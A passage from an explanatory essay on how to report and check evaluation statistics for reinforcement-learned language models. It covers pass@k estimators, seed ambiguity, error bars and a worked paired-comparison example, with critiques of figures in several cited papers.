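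Yang and colleagues made eight such comparisons on AIME, with two starting models, two training algorithms and two years of the competition. Guided-RLVR solved one more problem than the best competing method in six of them and the same number in the other two. This consistency is some evidence for their conclusion that the method broadens coverage, but the comparisons share problems and starting models, and in most of those six a single lucky sample could reverse the lead. The gain over ordinary GRPO with Qwen3-4B is much more convincing. Guided-RLVR solved 25 problems to GRPO's 19 in one year and 23 to 16 in the other.

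Greedy decoding avoids sampling noise, but it can change the result of a comparison. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, the starting model solved 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with greedy decoding and the model trained with PPO solved 7, a drop of 33 percentage points. With random sampling, pass@1 fell from 50.7% to 41.3%, a drop of 9 points.

Of the PPO model's greedy outputs, 57% were longer than 8,000 tokens, compared with 15% of its sampled outputs. The limit was 12,000 tokens, so the software probably cut off some greedy outputs before they reached an answer. If both tests used the same trained model, most of the apparent damage came from the decoding method.

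### Which runs, and how many samples

"Averaged over 4 seeds" could mean four evaluations of one trained model, or four training runs with one evaluation each. The phrase also leaves out the number of samples per problem. Suppose the score from one pass through a 30-problem benchmark, with one sample per problem, has a standard deviation of 5 points. Four evaluation seeds then give a standard error of 2.5 points with one sample per problem, and 0.4 points with 32. If the four seeds are training runs, neither figure is right, because the models also differ.

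Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SALT*, change how GRPO weights the samples in a group. They write in one place that they "run each experiment five times" and in another that they run validation five times. The first could mean that they repeated the training as well, while the second suggests five evaluations of the same model. Their main tables give averages without a spread. An appendix gives 95% intervals over five "matched seeds", which could be training seeds or evaluation seeds.

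The intervals are also surprisingly narrow. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, Chang and colleagues report that pass@8 rose by 3.6 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 4.6. Xu and colleagues, who also used eight samples per problem on this benchmark, found a standard deviation of 5.5 points between evaluations. If the SALT evaluations varied as much, an average of five would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 3.5. The 95% interval would extend about 7 points on either side of the gain, instead of about 1. Publishing the five scores for each model would let readers find out why the intervals are so narrow.

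### What the ± can mean

Researchers use ± for a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a 95% interval, so readers can't interpret a result such as 62.0 ± 2.0 over four runs without knowing which one the ± stands for.

| If 2.0 is | 95% interval for the true average |
|---|---|
| the standard deviation of the runs | 58.8 to 65.2 |
| the standard error of their average | 55.6 to 68.4 |
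| half the width of a 95% interval | 60.0 to 64.0 |

The first two rows use the t distribution's multiplier for four runs, 3.18.

Zhang and Zhang give enough information for a reader to test their claims. For their 1.7-billion-parameter model, the number after ± is the sample standard deviation over training seeds 42, 1234 and 2027. They evaluated each final model once, with 32 samples per problem.

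Averaged over all the problems in five benchmarks, their method scored 46.58 ± 0.16, compared with 45.07 ± 0.19 for AGRO, the most similar earlier method. Each method was run three times, so the difference of 1.51 points has a standard error of √((0.16² + 0.19²)/3), or 0.14, and the lead is clear on these problems. On AIME 2024 alone, the scores were 11.11 ± 0.89 and 9.27 ± 1.15. That difference is 1.84 points, or 2.2 times its standard error of 0.84. With three runs of each method, it would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error to reach the usual 5% significance level.

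For their 4-billion-parameter model, Zhang and Zhang used only seed 42. Naming the seed helps others repeat the run, but a single run doesn't show how much the scores vary. Their method led AGRO by 1.17 points. This would also be a clear lead if the larger model's runs varied as little as the smaller one's, but readers can't check that from one run.

The distillation study by Deshmukh and colleagues shows the risk of reporting a single training run. The untrained model scored 0.709 on MATH-500. The three training runs scored 0.749, 0.688 and 0.311, so only the first beat the untrained model. One table reports only that first run, as 0.749 ± 0.003, where the ± covers only evaluation seeds. Deshmukh and colleagues call the results in this table suggestive rather than conclusive because they come from single models.

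In another of their tables, "± 0.000" has more than one meaning. For Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on hard MATH problems, it means that all three training runs scored zero. For OLMo-2-7B, it means that only one run finished, because the other two ran out of memory. A footnote explains this, but a dash would have been better than a zero, because a single run has no standard error.

In the same table, OLMo-2-7B trained with GRPO on tool-use tasks scored 0.171 ± 0.171 on the hard tasks, where the ± is the standard error over three training runs. When three scores can't be negative, their standard error equals their mean only if two of them are zero, so the runs must have scored about 0, 0 and 0.51. On ordinary held-out tasks, where the untrained model had scored about 0.84, the trained model scored 0.140 ± 0.140, which means about 0, 0 and 0.42. Two of the three training runs had therefore destroyed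 the model's ability to do the ordinary tasks, which would have been obvious from a list of the three scores.

### Checking a score against its sample size

On a small benchmark, only certain scores are possible. With one sample on each of 30 problems, for example, every score is a multiple of 3.33%. A reader who knows the number of problems and samples can check whether a published score is possible.

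For pass@8, Chang and colleagues state that they drew eight samples per problem in each evaluation, so a problem scores 1 if any sample passed and 0 otherwise. Five evaluations on 30 problems produce 150 of these scores, so their average must be a multiple of 1/150. GRPO's 59.3% is 89 out of 150, but SALT's 62.9% falls between 94 out of 150 (62.7%) and 95 out of 150 (63.3%). SALT's score therefore doesn't match the described procedure, though the cause may be harmless, such as a different number of runs.

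A similar check suggests that, in the work on multi-reward training, the researchers used a better estimator of pass@k than the one they described. Their definition counts the problems solved by at least one of the first k samples. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this would give a multiple of 3.33%, but they report a pass@3 of 63.00% for the starting model. That score fits the unbiased estimator with five samples per problem, which averages over the ten possible groups of three.

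### A comparison worked from the counts

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 30 problems before and after reinforcement learning, with 32 samples per problem each time. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the problems fall into three groups of ten, and that each model's results are the same for every problem within a group.

| Group of ten problems | Successes per problem, before → after | Change in success rate | Estimated pass@16, before → after |
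|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24 → 32 | +25 points | 100% → 100% |
| Medium | 8 → 16 | +25 points | 99.9% → 100% |
| Hard | 1 → 0 | −3.1 points | 50% → 0% |

The groups are the same size, so the mean reward is the average of the three success rates. Before training it is (24/32 + 8/32 + 1/32)/3, or 34.4%. After training it is (32/32 + 16/32 + 0/32)/3, or 50.0%. The gain is 15.6 points.

To calculate the error bar, the evaluator compares the two models problem by problem. The change is +0.25 on 20 problems and −0.031 on the other ten, which averages 0.156. The first 20 differ from the average by 0.094 and the other ten by 0.188, so the squared differences add up to 20 × 0.0088 + 10 × 0.0352, or 0.527. Dividing by 29 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.135, and dividing that by √30 gives a standard error of 0.025. The gain is therefore 15.6 points with a standard error of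 2.5, and the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 21 points.

Treating the two scores as coming from separate tests would give a standard error of 9.4 points, and the gain would no longer be statistically clear. The paired standard error of 2.5 points applies to claims about problems of this kind. For claims about these 30 problems alone, the standard error is 1.5 points.

Pass@16 uses the unbiased estimator, 1 − C(32 − c, 16)/C(32, 16), where c is the number of successes:

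- With 24 successes there are only eight failures, so every group of 16 samples contains a success and the estimate is 1.
- With eight successes, the share of groups without a success is 735,471/601,080,390, or 0.0012, so the estimate is 0.9988.
- With one success, half of the groups contain it, so the estimate is 0.5.
- With no successes, the estimate is 0.

The starting model's pass@16 is (1 + 0.9988 + 0.5)/3, or 83.3%. The trained model's is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 66.7%. A problem with 16 successes scores about 1 because almost every group contains at least one success. The change is −16.6 points.

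The change in pass@16 is 0 on the easy problems, 0.0012 on the medium ones and −0.5 on the hard ones. These values have a standard deviation of 0.240, so the standard error, calculated as before, is 0.240/√30 = 0.044. The mean change is −16.6 points, with a standard error of 4.4 points and a 95% interval from about −26 to −8.

The same counts give the scores at other values of k.

| k | Starting model | Trained model |
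|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| 8 | 72.7% | 66.6% |
| 16 | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 100% | 66.7% |

The starting model overtakes the trained model at k = 6. A report with only pass@1 would show a large improvement, and one with only pass@16 would show a large loss.

### Ten outputs out of 960

The whole fall in pass@16 comes from the ten hard problems, each of which the starting model solved once. Those ten successes are about 1% of its 960 outputs, so the evaluator should read all ten. If five were lucky guesses or verifier errors, the starting model's pass@16 would drop to 75% and the fall would be half as large.

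The result on any one hard problem could easily be due to chance, because a model with a success probability of 1/32 has a 36% chance of failing 32 times in a row. The ten problems together are stronger evidence. If both models had the same success rate on them, all ten successes would come from the starting model only about one time in a thousand.

This supports the claim that training made the hard problems harder for the model, but it doesn't prove they became impossible. After 32 failures on one problem, the 95% upper limit on p is 8.9%, and a p that high would give a pass@16 of 78% on that problem. After 320 failures across all ten problems, the upper limit on their average p is about 0.9%. The trained model's true pass@16 could therefore be as high as 14% on the hard problems and 71% on the whole benchmark.

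Real counts would also vary more than those in the example. If p were exactly 1/32 on all ten hard problems, the starting model would typically fail to solve three or four of them in 32 attempts each and would solve two or three of them more than once. This variation would make the standard error for the change in pass@16 closer to 5 points than to 4.4.

None of these error bars accounts for variation between training runs. The evaluator can therefore say that this trained model has a higher mean reward and a lower pass@16 than its starting model, but not that the training method generally has this effect.

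### Writing it up

If the evaluator used common settings, the results paragraph could read as follows.

> The starting model and one trained model (training seed 1) each generated 32 samples on each of 30 problems, with evaluation seed 7, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Math-Verify checked the final answers. Mean reward rose from 34.4% to 50.0%, a gain of 15.6 points (standard error 2.5). Pass@16, calculated with the unbiased estimator, fell from 83.3% to 66.7%, a drop of 16.6 points (standard error 4.4). The standard errors come from paired differences across problems. They account for the choice of problems and sampling noise, but not for variation between training runs. The drop in pass@16 comes from ten problems that the starting model solved once in 32 samples and the trained model did not solve. The trained model may still solve them occasionally. With only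 one training run, these results do not show what the training method does on average.

Along with the paragraph, the evaluator should publish:

- **Counts.** The number of successes on each problem, for each model. In this example that is only 60 whole numbers, and readers can use them to recalculate every score and error bar above. If rewards have degrees of success, readers need the reward of every sample.
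- **Calculation.** The number of samples per problem (n), every k, and the estimator.
- **Sampling settings.** The prompt, temperature and top-p for each model.
- **Token limit.** The limit, and how many outputs reached it. Deshmukh and colleagues found that a 700-token limit during training, shorter than most attempts at MATH problems, reduced accuracy on held-out problems from 0.39 to 0.16.
- **Verifier.** Its name, version and configuration, and the outputs themselves if possible, so that others can score them again.
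- **Seeds.** The evaluation seeds and training seeds in separate lists, with the score of each training run and a note of any that crashed.
- **Error bar.** Whether the ± is a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval, and whether it measures variation between samples, problems, evaluation runs or training runs.
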